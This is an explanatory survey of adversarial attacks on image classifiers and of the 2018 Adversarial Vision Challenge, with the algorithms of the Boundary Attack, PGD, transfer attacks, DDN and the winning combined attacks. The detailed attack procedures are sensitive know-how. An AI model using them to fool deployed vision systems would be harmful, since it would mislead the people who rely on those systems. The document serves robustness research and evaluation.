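# Combining gradient-based and decision-boundary attacks on image classifiers

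## Adversarial examples, decision boundaries and what an attacker can see

An adversarial example is an image that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that an image classifier misclassifies it. The classifier, usually a neural network, uses the pixel values to compute a score for each class (such as tiger cat, bus or stop sign) and outputs the class with the highest score. The change to the image can be too small for a person to notice. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) fooled GoogLeNet, a network that classifies photographs, by shifting pixel values by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record.

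Attackers look for such images in two main ways. Gradient-based attacks compute how the network's output would change with each pixel, then shift every pixel in the direction that makes an error more likely. Decision-boundary attacks use only the network's answers and search along the boundary where the answer changes. Each method can fail where the other works, and researchers have been combining and comparing them since at least the 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge.

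### Boundaries and distances

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, so one can treat it as a single point in a space of 150,528 dimensions. The classifier carves that space into regions, one or more for each class. The decision boundary is the set of points at which its answer switches from one class to another, and the attacker wants a point just across that boundary from the original image. With $x$ for the original and $x'$ for the altered image, the problem is

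$$\min_{x'} \|x' - x\| \quad \text{such that the classifier gives a wrong answer on } x'.$$

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any class other than the true one, while a targeted attack must produce a specific wrong class chosen beforehand, which is harder. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) used targeted attacks on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes, because an untargeted attack could succeed there by causing only a minor error, such as mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman.

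The bars in the formula stand for a distance, and most of the literature uses one of two. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single value. The two can rank the same changes in opposite orders, so we can infer little about one from a result under the other. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and an attacker shifts all 150,528 of them by 1/255, the L∞ distance is about 0.004 and the L2 distance about 1.5. If the attacker instead changes one value from 0 to 1 and leaves the rest alone, both distances are 1. The second change is therefore 255 times larger than the first under L∞, but smaller under L2.

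Attacks also differ in what they optimise. A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest perturbation that succeeds, as in the formula above. A fixed-budget attack takes a limit $\varepsilon$ on the perturbation, such as 8/255, and tries to maximise the classifier's error within it. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony et al., 2024) sets out the measure that goes with each. For minimum-norm attacks it is usually the median distance over a set of test images, which is the budget at which half of the attacks succeed. For fixed-budget attacks it is the success rate at $\varepsilon$, or its complement, robust accuracy, which is the share of images that the model still classifies correctly under attack. Distances from a minimum-norm attack give a curve of robust accuracy against budget, since one can count how many fall under any limit. A fixed-budget attack gives only one point on that curve, and its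 median distance means little because it does not minimise the perturbation within its limit.

Both measures make the model look more robust than it is. An attack that finds an adversarial example at distance 2 shows only that the boundary is no further away than that, and a failed attack doesn't prove anything about the boundary's distance. Rauber, Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Foolbox*, a software library of attacks, called finding the true minimum perturbation close to impossible in practice. They advised testers to run as many attacks as they could and keep the smallest perturbation found.

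### Four levels of access

Which attacks are open to an attacker depends on what the attacker can see of the target.

| What the attacker has | Attack family | How the search works |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters and gradients (white-box) | Gradient-based | Compute how the loss changes with each pixel, and move accordingly |
| Confidence scores for the classes | Score-based | Change the image a little, compare scores, and estimate the gradient from the difference |
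| The output label alone | Decision-based, or hard-label | Look for the places where the label flips |
| No queries at all | Transfer | Attack a surrogate model that the attacker owns, then try the result on the target |

The last three rows are all black-box attacks. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) and *GuidedRay* (2026), a paper on hard-label attacks, both divide the field this way. A query is one image submitted to the target to see its output, and queries are the main resource used by attacks in the second and third rows. An attacker with full access can also run every attack lower in the table.

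In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) argued for treating the label-only setting as its own category, mainly because outsiders can rarely see the scores inside a deployed system. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) still give that reason in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, citing cloud vision services and biometric recognisers. Early experiments on commercial services support it less well than one might expect. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) discarded the probabilities that Amazon's service returned, and Brendel's group withheld the scores that Clarifai returned from their own attack. The label-only setting is perhaps best seen as a worst case for the attacker.

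### Following the gradient

Training a network means lowering a loss $L$, a number that is large when the network gives the correct class $y$ a low probability. An attacker wants to raise it. The derivative of the loss with respect to the pixels, $\nabla_x L$, tells for each pixel value whether increasing it would raise or lower the loss. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, moves every value by the full budget in the direction that raises it:

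$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big).$$

One gradient computation is enough to make an adversarial example. Goodfellow and colleagues explained this by starting from a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixel values. If there are $n$ values and the weights have average size $m$, shifting each value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign changes the score by $\varepsilon m n$. This change grows with $n$, while the L∞ distance stays at $\varepsilon$. For 150,528 values, weights of average size 0.01 and a shift of 0.007, the score moves by more than 10. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. They argued that neural networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for the same attack to work. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a shift of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 made one small network misclassify 89.4% of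 the altered images.

Where the loss surface curves, a single long step can miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))\big).$$

After each step, the projection $\Pi$ moves the image to the nearest point within the budget, which for L∞ means clipping every value to within $\varepsilon$ of its value in the original image. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started PGD from random points inside the budget, up to 100,000 of them for a single image. The runs ended in many different places but at very similar values of the loss. From this they conjectured that no attack that uses only gradients would do much better than PGD. The evidence is limited to the networks they tested, and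 the conjecture does not cover attacks that use something other than gradients.

PGD is a fixed-budget attack. Two older gradient attacks, both very often used as baselines, instead look for the smallest change that causes misclassification. At each iteration, DeepFool approximates the classifier as linear, finds the nearest class boundary under that approximation, and steps towards it. The Carlini & Wagner attack uses a more careful iterative optimisation that balances misclassification against the size of the change.

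### Borrowing a gradient from another model

An attacker without access to the target's gradients can use a transfer attack, which computes an adversarial example from the gradients of a surrogate model and submits it to the target, hoping it will fool both. It often does, which Papernot and colleagues attribute to the models having similar decision boundaries. They also showed that the attacker doesn't need the target's training data. Their method starts with a handful of images, has the target label them, and trains a surrogate on the labels. It then uses the surrogate's derivatives to generate new images in the directions where the surrogate's output varies most, and has the target label those too. After 800 queries, adversarial examples from a simple surrogate fooled an Amazon-hosted model 96.19% of the time and a Google-hosted one 88.94% of the time.

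Both models recognised MNIST digits, an easy case. Brendel and colleagues objected that nobody had shown that this kind of surrogate training works on more varied photographs. Even with good surrogates, attacks on photographs transfer unevenly. Wang and colleagues ran more than a hundred transfer attacks under the same conditions, with ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, as the surrogate and an L∞ budget of 16/255. Ten steps of the iterated fast gradient method fooled ResNet-50 itself on 99.6% of images. The same altered images fooled ViT, a vision transformer with a quite different design, on 7.5%. Adding momentum, so that each step also uses the gradients from earlier steps, raises the figure for ViT to 14.5%, and GRA, one of the stronger gradient variants in the comparison, raises it to 46.3%.

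An attacker without query access to the target cannot tell which half a given image falls in. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) warns that under permissive test settings, a high success rate can come from a lucky choice of surrogate and overstate how well the attack transfers.

### Walking along the boundary

The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues needs neither gradients nor a surrogate model. It starts with an image that is far from the original and that the classifier already gets wrong, then moves towards the original, whereas most attacks start at the original and move away until the label changes.

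1. Draw every pixel value at random between 0 and 255, and repeat until the classifier's answer differs from the true class. The result looks like static. For a targeted attack, start from a real photograph of the target class instead.
2. Draw a random direction and scale it to a small fraction $\delta$ of the current distance from the original. Take the step, then project the result onto the sphere that has the original at its centre and passes through the current point. The image has moved sideways and its distance from the original is unchanged.
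3. Query the classifier. If the label is no longer wrong, throw the step away and draw another direction. If it is still wrong, take a small step straight towards the original.
4. Query again, and keep the new image only if the label is still wrong.
5. Adjust the two step sizes and return to step 2.

A smooth boundary is nearly flat at small scales, so about half of all short sideways steps from a point on it land on the adversarial side. If far fewer than half do, the steps are too long for the boundary to be nearly flat over that distance, and the attack reduces $\delta$. If half or more do, it increases $\delta$. The inward step adapts the same way, shrinking when too many attempts fail. Near the closest point of the boundary there is little room to move inwards, so the inward step shrinks towards zero and the attack stops.

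The attacker learns only whether each trial image is still adversarial, yet the resulting distances were close to those of gradient attacks with full access to the model. The table below gives the median squared L2 distance per pixel value for untargeted attacks in the 2017 experiments, where smaller is better. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes, and the last three columns are for networks trained on ImageNet.

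| Attack | MNIST (×10⁻³) | CIFAR-10 (×10⁻⁶) | VGG-19 (×10⁻⁷) | ResNet-50 (×10⁻⁷) | Inception-v3 (×10⁻⁷) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient method | 42 | 25 | 10 | 10 | 9.7 |
| DeepFool | 4.3 | 5.8 | 1.9 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Carlini & Wagner | 2.2 | 7.5 | 5.7 | 2.2 | 0.76 |
| Boundary Attack | 3.6 | 5.6 | 2.9 | 1.0 | 0.65 |

The Boundary Attack, which uses only random steps and the classifier's yes-or-no answers, came close to matching attacks that use the full gradient. In the untargeted setting, it came first on CIFAR-10 and second everywhere else. On ResNet-50, its perturbations were about 15% longer than DeepFool's, after taking the square root of the reported squared distances. The comparison may favor it a little, since the Carlini & Wagner attack ran at its default settings. In the targeted setting, Carlini & Wagner won on all three networks tested.

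Averaged over 20 images on ResNet-50, the Boundary Attack used 1.2 million forward passes (one query each). Carlini & Wagner used 16,000 forward passes and as many gradient computations, and DeepFool used 7 forward passes and 37 gradient computations. Brendel and colleagues noted that the Boundary Attack makes most of its progress early, and that far fewer queries are enough for a change people cannot see. In one targeted example, about 10,000 queries turned a picture of a Dalmatian into what a person would recognise as a cat, while the network still classified it as a Dalmatian. Against Clarifai's brand and celebrity recognisers, some perturbations were as small as those on the ImageNet networks, but most were several orders of magnitude larger and sometimes faintly visible.

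Most of those 1.2 million queries were wasted, because each random direction was chosen without using what the earlier ones revealed. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) calls the search blind, and Xu and colleagues make the same criticism. Later decision-based attacks try to use the results of their queries to guide the search. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) sorts them into boundary-search attacks, which keep moving along the boundary as the original attack did, and ray-search attacks, which look for the direction from the original image in which the boundary is nearest. HopSkipJump, the best-known later boundary-search attack, queries many random points around its current position on the boundary and averages the results to estimate which way the boundary faces.

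A ray-search attack can get useful information from a single label. Suppose the attacker knows that the boundary lies at distance $r$ along some direction. The attacker can tilt the direction slightly and query the image at the same distance. If the classifier mislabels the image, the boundary is closer than $r$ along the new direction; if the label is correct, the boundary is farther away. From many such queries, the attacker can estimate how the distance changes with direction, then use that estimate as a gradient to reduce the distance. This requires only labels, but it still takes many queries.

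### Masked gradients and adversarial training

Gradient-based attacks have a different problem, called gradient masking, in which the gradient is useless even when an adversarial example is close by. Papernot and colleagues used the term for defences that produce a model without useful gradients, and showed that an attacker can get round these defences with a surrogate trained on the model's labels.

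Defensive distillation, an early defence, shows how it happens. A classifier turns its raw scores $z_i$ into probabilities by the rule

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

where the temperature $T$ is normally 1. The defence trains a network at a high temperature, trains a second network on the first one's probabilities at the same temperature, and then puts the second into use at $T = 1$. Take two classes and $T = 100$, and say that training leaves the correct class 500 points ahead. At $T = 100$ the wrong class has a probability of about 0.7%. At $T = 1$ it has a probability of $e^{-500}$, which a computer working in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient of the loss is proportional to that probability, so it vanishes as well and the fast gradient method has no sign to follow. But the class with the highest score is the same at every temperature. The boundary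 has not moved at all.

In the first tests, distillation cut the success of gradient attacks from nearly 100% to 0.5%. Brendel and colleagues recount that success returned to almost 100% once attackers differentiated the raw scores instead of the probabilities. Their Boundary Attack doesn't use gradients, and it found adversarial examples on the distilled networks without needing such a change. With distillation, the median squared distance between original and adversarial images rose from 3.6 to 4.2 thousandths on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 it rose from 5.6 to 13 millionths, which they called fairly similar, though it makes the perturbation about 50% longer. Distillation may have added a little real robustness on CIFAR-10, but far less than the first tests suggested.

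Adversarial training, the more direct defence, generates adversarial examples against the model while it trains and teaches it to classify them correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with the fast gradient method on MNIST, giving the clean and altered versions of each image equal weight. The error rate on fast-gradient examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on images with random noise of the same size had little effect, with error rates of 86.2% in one version and 90.4% in another, which fits their point that noise cancels out.

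A model can pass that test without being robust. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, pointed out that training against a one-step attack rewards two different outcomes. The model may become robust, or its loss surface may bend sharply around each training image so that the one gradient the attack computes points somewhere harmless. They found the second outcome in an Inception v3 network trained on ImageNet against a one-step attack. Examples computed from the network's own gradient gave an error rate of 26.6%, while examples transferred from Inception v4, an undefended network, gave 36.3%. An attacker with full access should never do worse than one without it, and Athalye and colleagues list this reversal among the signs of masking. Another sign is that random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none. By their count, seven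 of the nine defences they examined from one 2018 conference relied on masking. More recently, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found that the defence's loss surface was so spiky that plain gradient descent was unlikely to succeed.

Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD instead. If no attack that uses only gradients does much better than PGD, as they conjectured, then a network that withstands PGD should withstand the other gradient attacks too. Formally, they looked for parameters $\theta$ that minimise the worst loss an attacker can reach within the budget, averaged over the data:

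$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x', y) \Big].$$

Their 2017 CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly. With a perturbation limit of 8 on the 0–255 scale, its accuracy was 56.1% against the fast gradient method and 45.8% against 20 steps of PGD. Accuracy was 64.2% against PGD examples transferred from a separately trained copy with the same defence, and 86.0% against those from a copy without it. One would expect this order if the defence does not mask gradients, because attacks should be stronger with more steps and with full access to the network. Examples from the undefended copy barely transferred, lowering accuracy by only 1.3 points from the clean-image figure.

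A tester who runs only PGD may mistake masking for robustness, and one who runs only transfer attacks may have picked the wrong surrogate. A pure boundary walk avoids both mistakes but needs perhaps a million queries per image. Combined attacks try to use the gradient to choose a direction and the label to check the result. Even a rough direction helps the boundary walk waste fewer queries. A bad gradient can slow the walk but cannot make a failed attack look successful, because the walk accepts a step only when the label confirms it. It is harder to decide how far to trust the gradient. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* observes that several combined attacks set the weight of the surrogate's gradient by trial and error, with no good rule for cases where it points well away from the target's own gradient.

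## The 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge and its winners

The Adversarial Vision Challenge, held in the second half of 2018, tested attacks of both kinds on the same models under the same rules. It was a contest at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference then still called NIPS. Its organisers came from the University of Tübingen, Google Brain, EPFL in Lausanne and Pennsylvania State University. They included Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, who had devised the Boundary Attack, and Papernot, who had shown how to train a surrogate model on a target model's labels.

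Entrants in a 2017 contest at the same conference could not query the target at all, while the earlier Robust Vision Benchmark, run by the Tübingen group, let attackers see gradients and confidence scores. In *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2020) thought the first format was too easy on defenders and the second was unrealistic as a security test. They also thought gradients and scores were too easy to mask to be very useful. The 2018 challenge therefore gave attackers only the label, for up to 1,000 queries per image.

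### The rules

The contest had a robust model track for classifiers and two attack tracks, one untargeted and one targeted. From 18 July to 1 November the organisers ran new entries against the strongest opponents so far, so that attackers and defenders could adapt to each other. Entrants could submit up to five times a day in each track.

The photographs were in the format of Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 100,000 images of 64 by 64 pixels in 200 classes. Brendel and colleagues ruled out full ImageNet because it needs so much computing that people would have been kept from taking part, and CIFAR-10 because its images are so small that even humans often struggle with them. Using smaller images makes it harder to generalise from the results to full-size photographs. A Tiny ImageNet picture has 12,288 pixel values, about a twelfth as many as a 224 by 224 pixel picture, so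 a random search has far fewer directions to cover.

The organisers collected the test images themselves and released another 500 for development. They report that the final used 500 secret images that had not been used in earlier rounds. They also report a total of 600 test images, which is hard to reconcile with a final on 500 after two rounds that each used 200 new images. The original proposal, *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2018), planned for 4,500 test images, 500 of them for the final, and the figure of 500 may have been carried over into the later text.

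A thousand queries is very few for a decision-boundary attack, since the original Boundary Attack had needed over a million. A Tiny ImageNet picture can change in 12,288 independent directions, and an attacker with that many queries cannot try even a tenth of them. The limit favoured attackers with prior information about which directions to try, and a surrogate model's gradient is an obvious source of it.

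Two rules protected the attackers. Each classifier had to be deterministic, always giving the same image the same label. Otherwise a defender could have randomised the labels near the boundary, and an attacker limited to 1,000 queries could hardly have repeated each one to find the majority label. Each classifier also had to be stateless, treating every image independently. Otherwise it could have stored the clean image and given altered versions the same label. A commercial service doesn't have to follow either rule, and it could be a harder target than the models in this contest if it checks for long runs of nearly identical images from one customer.

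The challenge also limited each classifier to 40 milliseconds per image on a K80 graphics processor, and each attack to 900 seconds per batch of ten images. Even against the slowest permitted classifier, 1,000 queries took only 40 of the 90 seconds available per image, so an attacker could spend the rest computing gradients on surrogate models.

### The two scores

Both scores use the L2 distance. Let $d(a, m, s)$ be the distance between image $s$ and the adversarial example that attack $a$ found for it against model $m$. With $S$ for the set of test images, $A_5$ for the five best attacks and $M_5$ for the five best models, the scores are

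$$\text{ModelScore}(m) = \operatorname*{median}_{s \in S} \; \min_{a \in A_5} d(a, m, s),$$

$$\text{AttackScore}(a) = \operatorname*{median}_{s \in S,\; m \in M_5} d(a, m, s).$$

The organisers took the smallest perturbation that any of the five attacks found for each image and scored each model by the median size over all images, with higher scores being better. They scored each attack by the median size of its own perturbations over all images and all five models, with lower scores being better.

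A toy example with three images, two attacks (P and Q) and two models (M and N) shows how this works.

| Image | P against M | Q against M | P against N | Q against N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 7 | 28 (failed) | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Third | 4 | 6 | 5 | 1 |

For model M, the smaller of the two distances is 3 on the first image, 2 on the second and 4 on the third, so its score is 3. For model N, the smaller distances are 2, 3 and 1, so its score is 2, which makes M the more robust model. Attack P's six distances, from smallest to largest, are 2, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 28, with a median of 4. Attack Q's are 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 and 8, with a median of 4.5 (halfway between 3 and 6), so P wins narrowly with the lower median.

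The 28 represents a failure. When an attack found no adversarial example, the organisers recorded the distance between the original image and a uniform grey one. With pixel values from 0 to 1, this distance is about 28 for an image whose values typically differ from the grey by 0.25. The exact penalty rarely matters, because the median doesn't depend on how large the distances above it are. P would still score 4 if it had found an adversarial example at distance 6 instead of failing. An attack could fail on nearly half of its cases and still win if it did very well on the others.

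The organisers' 2020 account leaves out another rule, published by AIcrowd, the contest's host. According to AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Robust Model Track)*, an image that the model misclassifies without any attack counts as distance zero, so ordinary accuracy affects the robustness score. If a model gets a quarter of the clean images wrong, the lowest quarter of its distances are zeros, and its median falls at the 33rd percentile of the distances for the images it gets right. If it gets more than half wrong, it scores zero. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images, so defenders had to balance robustness against accuracy.

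Neither score covers the L∞ distance, which much of the work on adversarial training uses, so the rankings hold only for L2.

### Scores that depend on the opponents

Removing one entry from the toy table can reverse a ranking. Without attack Q, model M's score stays at 3, but model N's rises to 5 (the median of 28, 4 and 5), so N now looks more robust than M. Removing model M instead gives attack P a score of 5 and attack Q a score of 2, so Q is the better attack. Finding the best models requires knowing the best attacks, and vice versa.

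Running every attack against every model on the full test set would have taken too much computing time. Brendel and colleagues calculate that 100 attacks, 100 models and 200 images, with 1,000 queries per image for each pairing, would require 2 billion queries, or up to 925 days on a single graphics processor. The organisers held a knockout instead. They ran all attacks against all models on ten images, advanced the better half of the entries to a round with twenty images, and so on until ten attacks and ten models remained, which they then tested on the full set. This reduced the computing time to at most 82 days. The organisers ran the knockout twice during the contest to update the top five, and once more for the final.

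They argue that the circular scoring did not affect the final, since every model was tested against every attack there. That seems mostly right, but an attack's score in the first knockout round came from the whole field, including many weak models. An attack that was below average against weak models but excellent against strong ones could have been eliminated early. There is no sign that this happened, and a serious contender probably ranked in the top half easily.

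The top-five system probably had more influence before the final, when entrants were tuning their attacks against five fixed models. Thomas Brunner and Frederik Diehl, who took second place in the targeted track, corresponded with other teams about their models. *Guessing Smart* (2018), which they wrote with two colleagues, reports that most of the winning models used variants of ensemble adversarial training, in which a network also trains on adversarial examples computed from other networks. Defences that filter noise out of the image, prominent the year before, were absent. The winning attacks had therefore succeeded mainly against adversarially trained networks, and might have ranked differently against other kinds of defence.

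### Entries and baselines

The robust model track drew 352 participants, the untargeted track 96 and the targeted track 63. Together they made well over 3,000 submissions.

The organisers supplied working baseline models and attacks for participants to build on. The three models were a standard ResNet-18, a ResNet-18 with a fixed pattern of noise built in, and an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Their trained weights were included, so every attacker had at least one robust surrogate from the start. None of the eight baseline attacks combined a gradient with a boundary walk. Of the five for the untargeted track, two added random noise, one was a shortened Boundary Attack, and two were transfer attacks that used the ResNet-50 as the surrogate, one taking a single gradient step and the other several. The three for the targeted track used only labels. They were the Boundary Attack, the Pointwise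 attack from Foolbox, and a method that blends in a picture of the target class until the label changes.

As a test, Brunner and Diehl entered the untargeted track with an attack that only guesses, without using gradients or walking along the decision boundary. It queries random points at a set distance from the original image and reduces the distance by binary search whenever one of them fools the model. With ordinary random noise, its median distance against the top five models was 11.15. With Perlin noise, a smooth, cloud-like pattern from computer graphics, the median fell to 4.28, which was enough for a place in the top ten.

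### The standings

Four teams shared the six prize places in the attack tracks.

| Track and place | Team | Type of attack | What the surrogate supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, first | JeromeR | Combined | Directions in which to look for the boundary, before a boundary walk |
| Untargeted, second | csy530216 | Boundary walk | Only the starting image |
| Untargeted, third | Petuum-CMU | Transfer | The whole perturbation |
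| Targeted, first | Petuum-CMU | Transfer | The whole perturbation |
| Targeted, second | ttbrunner | Combined | A preferred direction at each step of the walk |
| Targeted, third | JeromeR | Combined | Directions in which to look for the boundary, before a boundary walk |

JeromeR was Jérôme Rony and Luiz Gustavo Hafemann from ÉTS Montréal, and csy530216 was Shuyu Cheng and Yinpeng Dong from Tsinghua University. Petuum-CMU was a larger group centered on the company Petuum and Carnegie Mellon University, and ttbrunner was Brunner and Diehl from the Munich research institute fortiss.

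Four of the six entries used a walk along the boundary, and all six used a surrogate. Even csy530216, the closest to a pure boundary attack, started its walk from an image computed on the organisers' ResNet-50. No pure boundary attack won a prize, as one would expect with so few queries. The result might well have been different with a limit of 100,000 queries.

Another entry used a similar mixture. TJUMM, a group at Tianjin University, reports that its members Yucheng Shi and Siyu Wang took fourth place in both attack tracks. They announced a paper on their methods, and *Curls & Whey* (Shi, Wang and Han, 2019) later described an attack that follows a surrogate's gradient and then queries the target to trim the perturbation. The published attack also needs the target's loss, which an attacker cannot compute from labels alone, so the contest entry must have differed in at least that respect.

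AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Untargeted Attack Track)* lists the five best scores as 1.600, 1.639, 2.124, 2.224 and 2.293, without naming the teams or the round. If these are the final standings, JeromeR beat csy530216 by about 2%, and the median perturbation of the third-placed transfer attack was a third larger than the winner's. The order of the first two could easily have been different on another set of images, but the gap between first and third is less likely to be luck. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, a distance of 1.6 corresponds to a typical change of about 0.014 per value, or roughly four brightness steps out of 255.

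In the model track, Petuum-CMU came first, Wilson second and JeromeR third. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) presents the method behind the winning defence and reports that it beat the runner-up by 11.41%. This figure uses the mean distance, while the official score used the median, so the official margin may have been different.

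### How close the winners came to white-box attacks

After the contest, the organisers tested five models: the three prize-winning defences, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 baseline and a standard ResNet-18. They ran the five baseline attacks from the first round against each model, then the five best untargeted attacks from the final, then four gradient-based attacks with full access to the model. Brendel and colleagues conclude that the winning attacks came much closer to white-box strength than the baseline attacks, but they do not quantify the remaining gap.

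The reported limit of 1,000 queries per image applies to one attack. If the reported results use the smallest distance over the five attacks, as the model score does, then each image received up to 5,000 queries. There were also five baseline attacks, so the comparison between old and new attacks is still fair. The comparison with white-box attacks slightly overstates the winners' performance if read as the result of a single attack.

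In the same experiment, the three winning models held up substantially better than the two baselines against attackers who saw only labels, but little of this advantage remained when the attackers had full access. The true distance to the decision boundary doesn't depend on what an attacker can see, so much of the apparent gain probably came from protection against label-only attackers, and less of it from a more distant boundary.

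The organisers show, for a few images, the smallest perturbation that any of the five attacks found. The changes are clearly visible on pictures of a lighthouse and a bus, though not large enough to mislead a person, and are hard to see on a parking meter. The targeted perturbations are much larger and contain recognisable pieces of the target class, such as dog faces or parts of a pizza. The label "adversarial" does not quite fit perturbations this large, since the altered picture does contain some of what the classifier reports.

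Brendel and colleagues infer that hiding a deployed system's internals or limiting the number of queries is not enough to make it safe. The contest supports this, but because Tiny ImageNet is public, its attackers could train surrogates on the same photographs and the same 200 classes as the defenders. Attackers of a commercial service usually lack this advantage. The targets were also 2018 convolutional networks that classified small images.

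### What the ranking says about the two families

The table of winners is weak evidence that combined attacks are best when the attacker will accept any wrong class, or that pure transfer attacks are best when the attacker needs a particular one. Petuum-CMU was the only prize-winner with a pure transfer attack, so any comparison between the two kinds of attack is also a comparison between that team and the other three.

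The teams differed most obviously in their surrogates. In the untargeted track, JeromeR used eleven networks, six of them adversarially trained, while Petuum-CMU used a single robust ResNet-34. JeromeR might have won because it had more surrogates, whether or not its final boundary walk helped. In the targeted track, Petuum-CMU used two robust networks it had trained itself, while ttbrunner used two of the organisers' baselines, only one of which was adversarially trained. Petuum-CMU's transfer attack may have won that track because its surrogates were better. The number of surrogates cannot be the whole explanation, though, since JeromeR finished behind both teams in the targeted track. Its search along surrogate directions often found no image of the required class, and it then submitted a training photograph of that class instead.

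Both track winners had also entered strong defences. Petuum-CMU trained its surrogates by the same method as its winning model. Rony and Hafemann (2018) also list robust models trained with their own method among their surrogates in *NIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge*, the notes to their published code. Each team's attack was therefore scored partly against a model that its surrogates resembled. That model was one of five, so it supplied a fifth of the distances. Even if all of those had been tiny, the attack's median would have moved only to about the 38th percentile of the distances on the other four models. That shift is too small to explain a large lead, but it could decide a close race.

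The challenge had no separate contest for models that resist targeted attacks, so attackers in the targeted track faced models that had ranked highest against untargeted attacks.

Isolating the gradient's effect requires switching parts of a single attack on and off, and among the prize-winners, only Brunner and Diehl published such a test on the contest's models. With 1,000 queries per image, the plain Boundary Attack reached a median targeted distance of 20.2 against the top five models. Drawing its steps from Perlin noise reduced this to 15.1, and adding the surrogate's gradient reduced it further to 9.5. The gradient thus cut the distance by 37% with the rest of the attack held fixed, even though the surrogates were just the organisers' baselines. Nobody published the opposite test, which would measure how much a boundary walk improves a strong transfer attack. Rony and Hafemann ended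 their winning attack with a boundary walk, but they do not report the distances from before it.

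## The winning untargeted attack and its rivals

Rony and Hafemann's winning attack takes most of its information from surrogate models and uses the target mainly to measure distances. Brendel and colleagues print the algorithm, which has four stages:

1. Run two gradient-based attacks on each of eleven surrogates. Keep the direction of each perturbation and discard its length.
2. Search along each direction, starting from the original image, for the target's decision boundary. Begin with a short step, lengthen it exponentially until the target's label is wrong, then close in by binary search.
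3. Keep the nearest adversarial image found in any direction.
4. Refine that image with a boundary attack.

Five of the surrogates were trained normally, four were trained on adversarial examples from the team's own gradient attack, and two had ensemble adversarial training. All were ResNets, ResNeXts or DenseNets, which are related families of convolutional networks.

Two attacks on eleven surrogates give 22 directions. The team didn't publish how it divided the 1,000 queries, but we can work out a plausible split. Suppose the search starts at a distance of 0.1 and doubles it each time, and the boundary lies between 1.6 and 3.2. The sixth query passes the boundary, and seven halvings then locate it to within about 0.01. That makes 13 queries per direction and 286 for all 22, which leaves 714 for the boundary attack. Each step of that attack uses one or two queries, so it could take perhaps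 480 steps.

### How DDN finds a direction

The simpler of the two gradient attacks is the L2 fast gradient method, which computes the gradient of the loss at the original image and moves the image along the gradient itself rather than its sign. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) introduced the other, Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), as a faster alternative to the Carlini & Wagner attack.

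Carlini & Wagner minimise the squared size of the perturbation plus a constant $C$ times a penalty for failing to fool the network. If $C$ is too small, the result isn't adversarial, and if it is too large, the perturbation is bigger than necessary. The best value differs from image to image, so the attack has to search for it separately each time. On MNIST it ranged from $2^{-11}$ to $2^5$, a factor of about 65,000.

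DDN does without the constant. It keeps a running perturbation $\delta$ for the direction and a separate number $\varepsilon$ for the length, and updates both at every step:

$$\delta_k = \delta_{k-1} + \alpha\,\frac{\nabla_x L(x_{k-1}, y)}{\|\nabla_x L(x_{k-1}, y)\|}, \qquad \varepsilon_k = (1 \pm \gamma)\,\varepsilon_{k-1}, \qquad x_k = x + \varepsilon_k\,\frac{\delta_k}{\|\delta_k\|}.$$

The sign in the middle formula is plus if the network still classifies $x_{k-1}$ correctly and minus if $x_{k-1}$ is already adversarial. The perturbation therefore grows until it crosses the boundary and shrinks until it crosses back, while the gradient steps keep improving its direction. DDN then clips the pixel values to their legal range. For a targeted attack, it subtracts the gradient of the loss for the target class instead of adding the gradient for the true one.

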